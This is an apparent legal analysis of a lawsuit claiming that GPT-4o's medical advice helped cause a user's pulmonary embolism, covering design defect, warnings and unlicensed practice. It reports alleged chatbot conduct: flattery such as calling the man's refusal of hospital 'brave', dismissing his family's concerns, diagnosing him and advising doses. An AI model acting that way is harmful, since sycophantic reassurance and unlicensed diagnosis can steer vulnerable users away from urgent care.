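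In paragraph 90, Tech Justice Law quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o became "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing a single update, which it had withdrawn more than a month before Winters' first dizzy spell on June 4, so he was using a different version during the weeks that matter most. The admission proves that OpenAI knew about the hazard by then and shows how ratings can distort a model, but it does not prove that the restored version was defective. To prove that, Winters needs his own chats, such as the message in which the chatbot called his refusal to go to hospital "incredibly brave".

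**Follow-up offers.** GPT-4o often ended an answer by offering to do more. In February 2025 it offered Winters a treatment plan, and it later offered to "fine-tune" his supplement doses and to write a step-by-step plan for starting one antidepressant and adding another. Winters alleges that OpenAI designed these offers to keep him talking. The offers support his account of how general questions turned into treatment.

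Follow-up questions can also make a chatbot safer. Doctors ask them routinely, and a chatbot that asked about leg pain or breathlessness might have recognised a clot. The design fault, if there was one, was that ChatGPT offered the next stage of a plan when it should have checked whether the plan was safe. To show that OpenAI wanted longer sessions for their own sake, Winters will need internal documents about what the company measured and rewarded.

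**No cut-off in a medical crisis.** Paragraph 96 describes a moderation system that scores each message for several kinds of risk and acts when a score passes a threshold. Winters alleges that this system never blocked or ended his conversations, even though he reported worsening symptoms and repeatedly asked whether he needed professional help. Of the five features, this one connects most directly to the injury, because a timely instruction to go to hospital could have changed what he did.

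In paragraph 119, Tech Justice Law also mentions "compressed context windows" as a defect but never explains it. A context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The lawyers may mean that ChatGPT lost track of important facts in long chats, but they don't identify any such fact. ArentFox Schiff mentions, in connection with another suit, OpenAI's acknowledgement that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations. That acknowledgement would better support the same argument.

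### The safer design borrowed from copyright

Winters proposes an alternative design that OpenAI allegedly already had. According to paragraph 97, ChatGPT refuses requests to reproduce song lyrics or film scripts and stops the conversation. In paragraph 123, his lawyers argue that OpenAI could have made it do the same in a medical crisis but chose not to.

The comparison with song lyrics shows that OpenAI could build software that interrupts a chat, but it is much weaker evidence that the software could recognise a medical emergency. A request for lyrics usually names the song, and a filter can compare the answer with a known text. A filter has no equivalent text for checking a reply about groin tenderness, which may come from a strained muscle or a blood clot. The right response depends on the patient's other symptoms and recent history.

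False alarms would also be common, because most health questions are not emergencies. Suppose, for illustration, that one health conversation in 1,000 involves an emergency, and that a detector catches 90% of emergencies but wrongly flags 5% of the other conversations. In a million conversations, it would catch 900 emergencies and miss 100. It would also interrupt 49,950 people who were in no immediate danger, or about 55 for every emergency it caught.

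The harm from those false alarms depends on how ChatGPT responds. If it adds a sentence advising the user to call a doctor, a false alarm does very little harm. If it ends the conversation, thousands of people lose an answer they may have needed, and someone in real danger could be left without instructions. In the third claim, Winters goes further and calls for "hard stops for conversations involving medical care". Read literally, that would have blocked the answer that sent Bethany Crystal, the New York consultant with red spots on her legs, to an emergency room.

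Winters could point to a better alternative in his own chat history, GPT-4o's cautious answer about his numb thigh in October 2024. A similar answer in June 2025 would not have required a refusal or a cut-off. OpenAI would also have difficulty calling such a design infeasible, since the same model had already given such an answer. Winters would still have to show that OpenAI could have made the model respond that way reliably, after months of conversation and with a user who wanted reassurance.

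### Studies of chatbots' medical accuracy

Evidence about how often chatbots miss emergencies is relevant to the likelihood of harm. Tech Justice Law relies mainly on a 2026 paper by Ramaswamy and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*, which tested ChatGPT Health. Clinicians wrote 60 short patient cases covering 21 areas of medicine. The researchers presented each case under 16 conditions, producing 960 responses, and compared ChatGPT Health's advice on urgency with what the clinicians considered correct.

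ArentFox Schiff reports that ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 51.6% of the true emergencies. It did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes and worse where the danger was less obvious. It was also much more likely to change its recommendation when a case included false reassurance, with an odds ratio of 11.7. Winters was in a similar situation on June 8, when an ambulance crew told him he seemed stable and ChatGPT then told him to take it easy.

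The study has limits that OpenAI will certainly raise. The 960 responses came from only 60 cases, and only some of those were emergencies, so the 51.6% figure rests on far fewer than 960 independent examples. The cases were also written summaries, whereas real users leave out details and a chatbot can ask for them, so the test may overstate or understate the danger in ordinary use. It also could not reproduce months of flattery and stored memories, which are central to Winters' theory.

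Tech Justice Law overstates one result. In paragraph 108, it reports that crisis alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk" and concludes that ChatGPT Health became less reliable at sending people to an emergency room as their condition grew more acute. The alerts appear to be the messages ChatGPT Health shows to suicidal users. ArentFox Schiff lists them separately from the triage results and reports that they failed to appear in 10 of 14 test scenarios. Winters was not suicidal, so those failures have little to do with his injury.

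Winters could make more use of a randomised study from the Oxford Internet Institute, also published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, which the complaint doesn't cite. More than 1,200 people worked through medical scenarios and decided what the patient should do. Some used a chatbot, and others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The chatbot users chose the right course of action less than half the time and did no better than the others. GPT-4o was one of the three models in the study, so the study is evidence about the product Winters used.

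When the researchers gave the models the full details directly, they named a relevant condition about 94% of the time. ArentFox Schiff infers that most real-world error comes from users omitting symptoms and chatbots failing to ask about them. OpenAI could use this to blame the user, but even with complete information, the models recommended the right level of care only about 56% of the time. In June 2025, Winters needed to know whether to see a doctor more than he needed a name for his illness. The study's participants, however, were acting out scenarios and had no illness of their own to worry about. The study can show that GPT-4o was often a poor guide, but it didn't test whether, over several weeks, the model would discourage a frightened person from getting care.

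Newer models may be better. According to ArentFox Schiff, OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 and reported 71% fewer factual problems in health answers, drawing on more than 260 physicians' reviews of over 700,000 responses. Fewer factual errors would not necessarily mean better advice about urgency, which the Oxford researchers found lacking.

### What a later product can show about GPT-4o

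A product must be defective when the user receives it, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health six months after Winters' embolism. In paragraph 105, Tech Justice Law tries to connect ChatGPT Health to the embolism by asserting that it was "built on ChatGPT-4o's foundational architecture". It will need evidence for that, since OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT in August 2025. Models that share a broad architecture can also behave very differently after training.

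Even without that link, a jury could infer that an earlier general-purpose model probably missed many emergencies, since a later product designed for health questions missed half of those in a test. But the same result could help OpenAI on feasibility. If the company could not make a specialised product recognise emergencies reliably in 2026, Winters will find it harder to argue that OpenAI could easily have done so a year earlier.

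California's Evidence Code generally bars plaintiffs from using a defendant's later safety measures to prove negligence. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that this rule does not apply to strict liability. Winters may therefore be able to use OpenAI's later safeguards to support his first claim but not to prove negligence under his third. He would still have to show that the safeguards were feasible by July 2025.

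Tests of GPT-4o would provide the most useful evidence. Experts could send Winters' messages to the version he used, with and without the stored memories, and count how often it advises seeing a doctor. They could repeat the test with different safety instructions to see whether a small change would have produced better advice. For these tests, Winters' lawyers need OpenAI to preserve the model and its settings at least until trial, even though the complaint asks the court to order GPT-4o destroyed.

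### What the negligence claim adds

In the third claim, Winters' lawyers focus on the company rather than the product. They allege that OpenAI rushed the release, prioritized engagement, and gave GPT-4o conflicting safety instructions, which held back interventions that could have protected users.

OpenAI's knowledge is therefore central. Paragraph 77 cites OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, a public document describing the model's abilities and risks. OpenAI acknowledged there, in August 2024, that the effects of human-like behaviour, emotional overreliance and medical use needed more research. Winters can argue that a careful company would have finished that research, or at least restricted medical advice, before making the model more personal in 2025. OpenAI can reply that identifying a subject for research does not mean it knew the product was dangerous.

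Negligence is harder to prove in one respect, because Winters has to show that OpenAI acted unreasonably. Under *Barker*'s risk-benefit test, once he shows that ChatGPT's design caused his injury, OpenAI has to justify that design. If the court accepts that ChatGPT is a product, the third claim, for negligence, adds little to the first except a clear route to evidence about OpenAI's decisions.

A California Supreme Court decision from August 3, 2026, about two weeks after Winters sued, makes the third claim less independent than it looks. Patients who had taken an HIV drug made by Gilead conceded that it was not defective but argued that the company had negligently delayed a safer alternative. The court ruled against them in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (Groban, 2026), describing a defect as essential to any products-liability claim, whether for negligence or strict liability. It did not decide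 that a drug maker can never be liable without a defect, but it expressed "substantial doubt" about such a duty. Reed Smith's *No Duty to Innovate* (2026), a commentary that openly favours manufacturers, quotes the passage.

Winters is in a better position than the Gilead patients because he does allege a defect. But to win, he has to connect OpenAI's hurried testing to a defect in the GPT-4o he used. Proving only that OpenAI hurried its testing or could have built something safer sooner isn't enough.

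The third claim would matter most if the court decided that ChatGPT is not a product. Groban was interpreting the duties of companies that make products, but California's Civil Code separately requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure others. Kuhl's social media ruling shows that a negligence claim can survive when a product claim fails. In the mushroom case, however, Sneed also rejected negligence, holding that a publisher has no duty to check a book's accuracy. That reasoning applies less well to OpenAI, because Putnam was distributing other people's work, whereas OpenAI trained the model, chose its default settings and could change its behaviour at any time.

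## Failure to warn

Even if OpenAI could not have made GPT-4o safer, it might still be liable for not telling users about its remaining dangers. Winters makes this argument under strict liability in his second claim and under negligence in his fourth. Better warnings would have cost OpenAI very little, so the main difficulty is proving that he would have seen a doctor if he had been given one.

### Two versions of the duty

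Under strict liability, a company must warn of dangers that were known or knowable when it distributed the product. The California Supreme Court explained in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), an asbestos case, that this duty is close to negligence but stricter. For example, a company might reasonably decide not to warn because its own tests contradicted published research. That could defeat a negligence claim, but it does not excuse the company under strict liability if the prevailing science recognised the danger.

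The negligence claim instead depends on what a careful company would have said. In paragraph 162 of the complaint, Tech Justice Law lists clear restrictions on medical use, prominent notices that medical answers can be wrong and dangerous to follow, and an explicit warning not to substitute GPT-4o for professional advice.

Under either theory, the danger must be one that ordinary users would not recognise. By 2025 most chatbot users knew that chatbots made mistakes, and OpenAI will surely say so. Winters therefore needs to identify a more specific danger, and his best candidate is that GPT-4o discouraged people from seeking care. Even users who know that chatbots make mistakes may not expect one to argue against going to the hospital. Some of the other risks his lawyers list, such as "exposure to harmful content", have no obvious connection to his injury.

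### The warnings Winters received

In October 2024, ChatGPT advised him to consult a healthcare provider about his numb thigh, which was a reasonable caution for a symptom that was not urgent.

OpenAI also displayed a standing label, which paragraph 134 quotes as "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info." The label applies to any kind of error and doesn't mention health or explain how to check an answer. Winters says he repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it was certain he didn't need professional help, and he may have thought this was checking.

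OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2024), in force when Winters began using ChatGPT, included a more specific warning not to rely on its output as a substitute for professional advice. His lawyers therefore overstate their case in paragraph 162 by saying that OpenAI provided none of the warnings on their list. But few people read such terms, and a jury could easily decide that a sentence in a contract was not an adequate warning to a sick man.

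The chatbot's messages may also have undermined these warnings. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co.* (1973), the California Supreme Court accepted that a drug company's vigorous promotion could cancel out an otherwise adequate warning by persuading doctors to disregard the danger. Winters could similarly argue that answers calling his recovery plan "physiologically sound" cancelled out the label beneath them that recommended checking. The comparison is imperfect because Parke, Davis promoted its drug through a deliberate sales campaign, whereas software generated the messages to Winters.

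### The chart of disclaimers

Tech Justice Law supports its allegation about fading disclaimers with Figure 1 in the complaint, a chart of Winters' usage over time. The chart shows his requests for personal advice, the points at which ChatGPT encouraged him to rely on it, and the frequency of "healthcare professional" disclaimers. The lawyers don't explain who counted these or how.

To be evidence of a decline, the chart would have to show the share of health answers that carried a disclaimer. If, for example, ChatGPT had included a disclaimer in 4 of 10 health answers one month and 8 of 100 in a later month, the number of disclaimers would have doubled, but the share of answers with one would have fallen from 40% to 8%.

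The count depends just as much on how a disclaimer is defined. A search of the chats for the exact phrase "healthcare professional" would miss every referral the complaint describes. The October reply recommended a "healthcare provider", on June 4 ChatGPT mentioned a neurologist, and a few days later it referred to "a skilled provider". The last two referrals contradict paragraph 33, which says the disclaimers "disappeared". Paragraph 24 is easier to defend because it says only that there were fewer of them.

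A fair count would cover all his health conversations, with written rules for what qualifies and reviewers who don't know when each message was sent. It would also compare similar questions, because a request for a supplement schedule and a report of sudden dizziness don't call for the same caution.

Even a well-documented decline in disclaimers would not establish its cause. Winters blames longer conversations, but OpenAI also updated GPT-4o several times in early 2025, and an update could have made disclaimers rarer for everyone. An expert could distinguish between these causes by comparing how often disclaimers appeared late in long chats and at the start of new chats from the same weeks. If length was the cause, OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations would help Winters much more. If an update was the cause, he would want the records of who approved it.

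### OpenAI's knowledge of the danger

Winters' lawyers rely on OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) to show that the company knew about the risks. They allege in paragraph 132 that OpenAI had this knowledge "at the time GPT-4o was released", but the card is dated August 8, 2024, almost three months after the release and about two months after Winters started using the model. The gap probably won't matter much, because OpenAI kept supplying the model to him from its own servers until July 2025 and so had almost a year after publishing the card in which to warn him.

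A bigger problem is that the phrase Winters' lawyers quote about "emotional overreliance" and medical applications comes from a closing list of subjects OpenAI hoped others would explore, not from a finding that GPT-4o gave dangerous medical advice.

The card's section on health may be more useful to Winters, because it shows OpenAI knew that good exam results did not establish whether a patient could safely rely on the model. GPT-4o scored 84% on a set of college medicine questions, compared with 74% for its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo. But OpenAI cautioned that such tests measured only the models' clinical knowledge, not their usefulness in real-world work.

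An older document that his lawyers don't cite could be stronger evidence. A 2023 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* required businesses that built consumer medical tools on its models to tell users that AI was involved and that it had limitations. OpenAI also told these businesses that its models were not fine-tuned to provide medical information, and that they should never use the models to diagnose or treat serious conditions. So a year before GPT-4o, OpenAI considered a disclaimer necessary for other businesses' medical chatbots. OpenAI can answer that ChatGPT is a general-purpose service with its own label, but it would still have to explain why its own users needed less specific warnings.

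The figure of 230 million people a week seeking medical advice is weaker evidence than it looks. In paragraph 158 of the complaint, Tech Justice Law applies it to "ChatGPT-4o" without giving a date or source. OpenAI published the figure in January 2026, when it announced ChatGPT Health, as a count of people who asked health and wellness questions on ChatGPT generally. GPT-4o was no longer the default model by then, and many such questions concern diet or exercise. The complaint's introduction also says that "hundreds of millions" ask for health guidance daily rather than weekly. ArentFox Schiff instead treats 230 million as the number of people who used GPT-4o each week.

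The January 2026 figure suggests that medical use was already common in June 2025, since use on that scale is unlikely to have developed in six months. But it can't show what OpenAI knew at the time. OpenAI's usage data from 2024 and early 2025 would settle that question.

### The policy revision of October 2025

In paragraph 103, Tech Justice Law alleges that OpenAI "fundamentally shifted" its usage policies on October 29, 2025. It says that the earlier policies prohibited people from using ChatGPT to give medical advice to others, and that the new ones prohibited them from receiving personalised medical advice without a licensed professional.

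The two policies differ less sharply than this contrast suggests. The Verge reported in *No, ChatGPT hasn’t added a ban on giving legal and health advice* (2025) that the previous policy already barred users from providing tailored medical advice unless a qualified professional reviewed it and they disclosed the AI's role and limitations. *Usage policies* (2025), which OpenAI had posted by October 3, bars the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". OpenAI replaced "qualified" with "licensed", dropped the explicit disclosure requirement, and merged three sets of rules into one. Neither version mentions receiving advice.

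*No change in our terms* (Kanchwala, 2025) reports that OpenAI's head of health AI, Karan Singhal, wrote that the revision was "not a new change to our terms" and that the model's behaviour was the same. However, *OpenAI Restricts Use of ChatGPT for Medical Advice*, a blog post by the law firm Hooper Lundy, treats the revision as a new restriction, although on giving advice rather than receiving it. A lawyer interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* thought OpenAI wanted to shift responsibility to its users.

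The 2025 sentence was ambiguous, since a patient who asks ChatGPT for a diagnosis is arguably using it for the "provision" of medical advice. OpenAI has since narrowed the wording. In its *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since November 20, the rule covers people who build or offer AI tools that give tailored professional advice to "others", so someone who asks about his own symptoms does not break it.

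Winters would probably do better to accept OpenAI's account that the revision restated an existing rule. If the revision was a new precaution taken after his injury, California's rule on later safety measures could prevent him from using it to prove negligence. If it restated an existing rule, the earlier versions show that OpenAI already considered medical advice risky without professional review. Singhal's statement would then help Winters, because it confirms that the company's position was not new. However, none of these policies is much of a warning, because they are rules about permitted uses on a page that a man lying on his floor with a phone is unlikely to consult.

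### Whether Winters would have heeded a warning

Some American states presume that an injured person would have followed an adequate warning. California's Supreme Court has not adopted that presumption, so Winters must prove that the lack of a warning was a substantial factor in his injury. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), a mother who read only Spanish gave her baby aspirin without having the English label translated, and the child developed Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness. The court held that the label's contents could not have caused the injury, because she had not read them. Winters doesn't say whether he noticed ChatGPT's label. If he didn't, he can challenge its size and position, but he can't claim that its vague wording caused his injury.

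Both claims are weakest on whether a warning would have changed what Winters did. He had already disregarded advice from his church and family that was more direct than almost any warning OpenAI would have displayed. ChatGPT also referred him to professionals at least twice in June, if only in passing, and the complaint doesn't mention any resulting appointment. OpenAI can cite those referrals as rough evidence of how he would have responded to a warning.

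Winters argues that ChatGPT countered each doubt as he raised it. It dismissed his church members' worries and called explaining his illness to his wife "an impossible ask". It supported his idea of withdrawing from other people, telling him that "even Jesus needed a garden". When he admitted he was afraid, it replied that fear "feels like wisdom right now" but is "not always the voice of God".

According to paragraph 54, Winters also pointed out that ChatGPT had first discouraged medication and was now recommending it. ChatGPT acknowledged the contradiction but said his nervous system had needed to stabilise before it could handle drugs. This exchange helps both sides. Winters could already be sceptical in the way his lawyers say a warning would have made him, but a plausible explanation was apparently enough to overcome his doubts.

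Winters' best argument is that a warning from OpenAI would have given him information that his family and church could not. They could tell him that he looked ill and should go to the hospital, but they had no special knowledge of whether GPT-4o could diagnose dysautonomia, and ChatGPT had given him a reason to discount their opinions. A prominent statement from OpenAI that the model could not safely diagnose him would have been much harder to dismiss as the view of someone who didn't understand.

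He could still have asked ChatGPT about the statement, and it might have reassured him again. A notice that stayed on the screen during every health conversation would have had a better chance of persuading him than one he saw once when he signed up. But if only different answers would have persuaded him, the fault lay in GPT-4o's design, and the warning claims add little to the first and third claims.

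The test could become less personal under *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), a California Supreme Court decision about electroconvulsive therapy devices. For patients whose doctors would have passed on a stronger warning, the court asked whether a prudent person in the patient's position would then have refused the treatment. If a court applied the same approach to chatbots, Winters' distrust of doctors would matter less, though it might still count as part of his "position". The *Himes* court designed its approach for treatments that a doctor recommends, so Winters cannot count on it.

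Without it, the most persuasive evidence would be what Winters did after each cautious reply. If he called a doctor's office in October 2024 after ChatGPT told him to consult a provider, a jury could believe that a clear warning in June would have led him to call again. If he ignored that advice while ChatGPT was still giving it plainly, OpenAI will have a strong defense to both claims.

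## Practising medicine without a licence

In his fifth claim, Winters alleges that OpenAI broke two California licensing laws through ChatGPT and asks the court to presume negligence from those violations. If the court agrees, OpenAI will have to justify its conduct, and Winters won't need to show what a careful AI company would have done.

### How the presumption works

The presumption comes from California's Evidence Code. According to Public.Law's *Evidence Code section 669*, a court presumes that a person failed to take due care if:

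- the person violated a statute, ordinance or regulation
- the violation proximately caused death or injury, meaning that the link between them was close enough for the law to recognise
- the injury came from the kind of occurrence the law was designed to prevent
- the injured person belonged to the group the law was meant to protect.

The jury normally decides the first two elements and the judge the last two.

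Tech Justice Law addresses the four elements in paragraph 176 of the complaint. It alleges that OpenAI practised medicine without a certificate and that this caused Winters' embolism. It also argues that licensing laws exist to prevent harm from untrained practitioners, and that they protect members of the public seeking care, such as Winters. The last two points are fairly safe. The main dispute is over whether OpenAI violated the statute and whether the violation caused the injury.

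The presumption covers only carelessness, so Winters would still have to prove causation and the extent of his harm. Section 669 doesn't create a duty of care, as a state appeals court explained in *California Service Station Association v. American Home Assurance* (1998). A ruling that OpenAI owed its users no duty would therefore end this claim along with the other negligence claims. California courts generally treat negligence per se as a way of proving negligence rather than a separate claim, so a judge might fold the fifth claim into the third and fourth.

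OpenAI can rebut the presumption by proving that it did what a reasonably prudent person who "desired to comply with the law" would have done. It could cite its usage policies, its warning label and the model's occasional referrals to doctors. But a company trying not to practise medicine could have stopped its chatbot from telling a particular man what illness he had. OpenAI could argue more persuasively that in June 2025 no court or regulator had clearly told developers that a general-purpose chatbot's answers could count as medical practice.

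### Whether a company can diagnose through software

The main statute is section 2052 of the Business and Professions Code. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 2052*, anyone who "diagnoses, treats, operates for, or prescribes for" another person's condition without a certificate commits a crime. Penalties include a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in a county jail. The section also covers people who practise, or claim to practise, "any system or mode of treating the sick or afflicted in this state".

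OpenAI can violate section 2052 even though it is a company. Justia's *Business and Professions Code Section 2032* (2025) defines a "person" to include corporations and limited liability companies, though only human beings can obtain a licence. The Medical Board of California's *Enforcement Actions re Unlicensed Corporate Practice of Medicine* (2011) also applies the ban to corporations.

Winters' lawyers overlooked what may be their best legal support for the claim that OpenAI made a diagnosis. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 2038*, diagnosis includes any attempt "by any method, device, or procedure whatsoever" to establish whether someone has a disorder, even if the service is free. The definition specifically includes using machines to make a diagnosis and give the person a conclusion. Similar wording dates from 1951, long before language models, but it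 fits a system that received Winters' blood pressure readings and told him which diseases were unlikely.

OpenAI can reply that Winters used the machine himself. California's Attorney General considered a similar problem when a counselling organisation wanted to offer women pregnancy tests like those sold in pharmacies. *Assistance with Nonprescription Pregnancy Testing* (Deukmejian and Johnson, 1979) concluded that a woman could lawfully test herself and that an unlicensed person could teach the procedure in general terms. But an unlicensed counsellor could not interpret a particular woman's result, because that amounted to a diagnosis.

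Under that reasoning, much depends on whether ChatGPT was more like the test kit or the counsellor. The hospital note calling Winters' condition "self-diagnosed from the internet" supports OpenAI's view, but the chats mostly support Winters. ChatGPT interpreted his prostate blood test, much as the counsellors had hoped to interpret their clients' tests. The comparison is imperfect because the counsellors would have read each woman's test themselves, while nobody at OpenAI seems to have looked at Winters' results. Attorney General opinions also don't bind the courts.

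In January 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta advised that California law "does not allow delegation of the practice of medicine to AI". The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of the bill that became the second statute in this claim, quotes his advice. Bonta was writing about AI in health care, and his examples were decisions about patients' treatment. The advice still helps Winters because it assumes that software can do things that amount to practising medicine.

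Even a judge who accepts all this might hesitate, because section 2052 is a criminal law and courts are wary of stretching criminal laws to cover conduct that lawmakers never considered. A broad reading could also make companies that offer online symptom checkers criminally liable. OpenAI could also point to a new bill, which the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) supported in August, that would stop AI from independently performing clinical functions that require a licence. It could argue that California wouldn't need the bill if section 2052 already forbade this, though the bill is aimed at health facilities, clinics and group practices, not consumer chatbots.

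Section 2052 also may not apply because the complaint doesn't show that Winters was in California when he used ChatGPT. The words "in this state" appear in the part of the section about treating the sick, but not in the part about diagnosing and prescribing. Winters can therefore rely on the diagnosing and prescribing part and argue that OpenAI ran the system from San Francisco. OpenAI can cite *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), in which the California Supreme Court presumed that state laws don't apply to conduct outside California unless the Legislature clearly intended them to.

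### The acts that come closest

According to an older opinion from the California Attorney General, medical practice includes at least diagnosis, prescription and treatment. Winters alleges all three, but some of the acts that look most like a doctor's work are not connected to his embolism.

| Alleged act | Type | Resemblance to medical practice | Link to the embolism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting his prostate blood test, February 2025 | Diagnosis | Strong | None alleged |
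| Setting doses of allicin and berberine, March 2025 | Prescription | Moderate, since these are supplements | None alleged |
| Naming dysautonomia as the cause of his dizziness, June 2025 | Diagnosis | Strong | Close: it gave him a reason not to see a doctor |
| Planning his recovery in the recliner, June and July 2025 | Treatment | Strong | Close, if immobility caused the clots |
| Advising on hydroxyzine, nortriptyline and Lexapro, June 2025 | Prescription | Strong, unless a clinician had already prescribed them | Unclear |
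| Calling his groin tenderness "not something dangerous", July 2025 | Diagnosis | Moderate | Close: he asked hours before the emergency |

On June 22, ChatGPT told Winters to choose Lexapro over other antidepressants and promised to work out the right drug and dose with him. But ChatGPT can't write a prescription that a pharmacy would fill. If a clinician had already prescribed the drugs, OpenAI could describe the advice as information about an existing treatment. Winters also doesn't allege that any of these drugs caused his clots, so a jury could find that OpenAI prescribed without a licence and still award him nothing for it.

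Winters' strongest example is the dysautonomia diagnosis. When he asked ChatGPT to confirm one part of it, orthostatic hypertension (a rise in blood pressure on standing), it supported its reasoning by listing "diagnostic clues" from his symptoms, which is hard to describe as general education. The diagnosis also attributed his dizziness to dysautonomia, when it may have come from small clots.

### The exemption and paragraph 183

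California allows some unlicensed people, such as practitioners of alternative medicine, to treat clients. According to FindLaw's *Business and Professions Code § 2053.6*, they must first disclose in writing that they are not licensed physicians, explain the treatment and describe their training. The client must acknowledge this in writing, and the practitioner must keep the acknowledgement for three years.

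A practitioner who has done the paperwork still loses the exemption by doing any of eight things listed in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 2053.5*. They include wilfully diagnosing and treating a person in circumstances that risk death or serious harm, and recommending that someone stop taking prescribed drugs.

In paragraph 182, Tech Justice Law argues that OpenAI doesn't qualify for the exemption. But in paragraph 183, it writes that the defendants "did not" do the fourth or fifth of these things. Read literally, this clears OpenAI of two acts that would disqualify it from the exemption, and contradicts the accusation that it dangerously diagnosed and treated Winters. The lawyers almost certainly meant the opposite. OpenAI could quote the sentence against them, but they can correct it by amending the complaint.

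A simple correction would leave another problem, because Winters doesn't describe ChatGPT telling him to stop a prescribed drug. The third item, prescribing or administering prescription drugs, fits his antidepressant allegations better. These problems are unlikely to defeat the claim, though. The lawyers also say OpenAI never disclosed that GPT-4o was unlicensed, and the exemption requires both that disclosure and a signed acknowledgement. According to FindLaw's text, even a practitioner who follows every step can still be sued for negligence.

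### Whether ChatGPT implied that a licensed human was advising him

The second statute, section 4999.9, covers how an AI system presents itself through two rules, both in LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025). Subdivision (b) lets regulators enforce existing restrictions on professional titles against companies that develop or deploy AI. Subdivision (c) bans any "term, letter, or phrase" implying that a "natural person" with a health care licence is providing the advice. Tech Justice Law cites the first rule as subdivision (a)(1), but that subdivision gives licensing boards jurisdiction over violations.

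Winters doesn't quote any message in which ChatGPT called itself a doctor, a nurse or a human being. In paragraph 181, his lawyers rely on its "authority and confidence" and its use of his medical history. That is probably not enough, because a confident tone is not a term, letter or phrase, and software can sound expert without implying that a person is typing. Some of the messages are evidence against the claim. For example, when ChatGPT told him that drugs could help "with a skilled provider", it distinguished itself from the people who could prescribe them.

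The bill's history also suggests a narrower target. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) was concerned about chatbots that claimed to be doctors or therapists, including one on Character.AI called "Therapist" that described itself as a licensed counsellor. The Office of Assemblymember Mia Bonta (2025), who wrote the bill, described it as a way to enforce title protections when AI poses as a health professional.

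Winters' best reply is that the statute covers phrases that merely "imply" a licence. He could argue that ChatGPT implied one by using clinical vocabulary and promising to find the right dose with him. But he would still need a jury to believe that he thought a licensed human was behind the messages. His lawyers come closest to saying so in paragraph 177, where they allege that GPT-4o offered "the equivalent of licensed health care services". An equivalent service need not come from a licensed person, and subdivision (c) bans only the suggestion that it does.

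### A law that took effect too late

The timing is a bigger obstacle, because OpenAI cannot have broken section 4999.9 before it took effect on January 1, 2026. The governor approved the section on October 11, 2025, three months after Winters' embolism. Tech Justice Law gives the January date in paragraph 170, then alleges that violations of the section injured Winters but doesn't explain how.

California courts presume that a new law applies only to later conduct unless the Legislature clearly intended otherwise, as the state's Supreme Court held in *Evangelatos v. Superior Court* (1988). The text of section 4999.9 shows no such intention. Winters' only real argument against applying this presumption rests on *Western Security Bank v. Superior Court* (1997), in which the same court applied a new statute to earlier events because it merely clarified existing law.

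The bill's history gives Winters some support. In its analysis, the California Legislature acknowledged that existing law arguably already banned this behaviour, and described the bill as making existing protections "explicit" for AI. But the Assembly committee had described a "regulatory gap", and the enacted bill refers to the creation of a new crime or a change to an existing one. A court would probably conclude that the Legislature changed the law.

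Winning the clarification argument would not help Winters much, because the older rules that the bill supposedly clarified restrict professional titles, and he has not identified a title that ChatGPT used. Section 4999.9 may be more useful in the sixth claim, for unfair competition, where he also seeks orders about OpenAI's future conduct. He effectively has to rely on section 2052 for the fifth claim.

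### Whether the missing licence caused the harm

Even a clear violation of section 2052 might not have caused the injury. The classic case for this objection is *Brown v. Shyne*, which New York's highest court decided in 1926. A woman became paralysed after treatments from an unlicensed chiropractor. The trial judge told the jurors they could treat the lack of a licence as evidence of negligence, and they awarded her $10,000. The higher court reversed the judgment, reasoning that the treatment could have injured her only if the chiropractor had performed it badly, and that a missing licence didn't show that he had.

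New York's Legislature rejected that result in 1971 with a statute that treats unlicensed medical practice as initial evidence of negligence when the treatment helped cause the injury. California has no equally well-known decision on section 2052, so each side will have to argue from cases about other safety laws.

OpenAI could cite *Nunneley v. Edgar Hotel* (1950). A woman on a hotel roof sat on a mattress covering an air shaft and fell in. The wall around the shaft was lower than the law required, but the California Supreme Court would not let her rely on that violation, because the rule was meant to stop people from accidentally walking or stumbling into the shaft. OpenAI would argue that a missing certificate is similarly irrelevant, and that Winters must show what was wrong with the advice.

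Winters could respond by citing *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970). A father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the required warning sign. Nobody saw them drown, partly because there was no lifeguard. The same court made the motel's owners prove that their violation had not caused the deaths. Winters could ask for similar treatment, since a licensed doctor would have examined him in June and kept a record of what was wrong. His case for shifting the burden of proof is weaker than the Haft family's, though, because he survived and has a detailed log of his conversations.

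Winters also has an argument that the patient in *Brown* lacked, because software cannot get a licence. The chiropractor in that case could in theory have qualified for one and then given the same treatment, but OpenAI could have obeyed section 2052 only by keeping ChatGPT from diagnosing Winters. Without a reassuring diagnosis, he might have seen a doctor. This ties the violation to the injury more directly, although whether he would have gone remains a difficult question.

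Another part of *Brown* may help Winters more than the presumption. The New York court held that someone who offers medical treatment without a licence must show the skill and care of a licensed practitioner. If a California judge applied that standard to OpenAI, a jury would compare ChatGPT's advice with a careful doctor's rather than with other chatbots' answers. If a man could not stand, few doctors would defend coaching him back to his recliner without examining him or sending him to be examined.

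### Free speech and licensing laws

OpenAI can also argue that applying section 2052 to a chatbot's words would violate the First Amendment. That argument became stronger while Winters' lawyers were preparing the case. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, which reached the U.S. Supreme Court, a Colorado counsellor challenged a state ban on "conversion therapy" for minors, which includes attempts to change their sexual orientation. Two lower courts had treated the ban as a rule about professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally, so they required little justification from the state.

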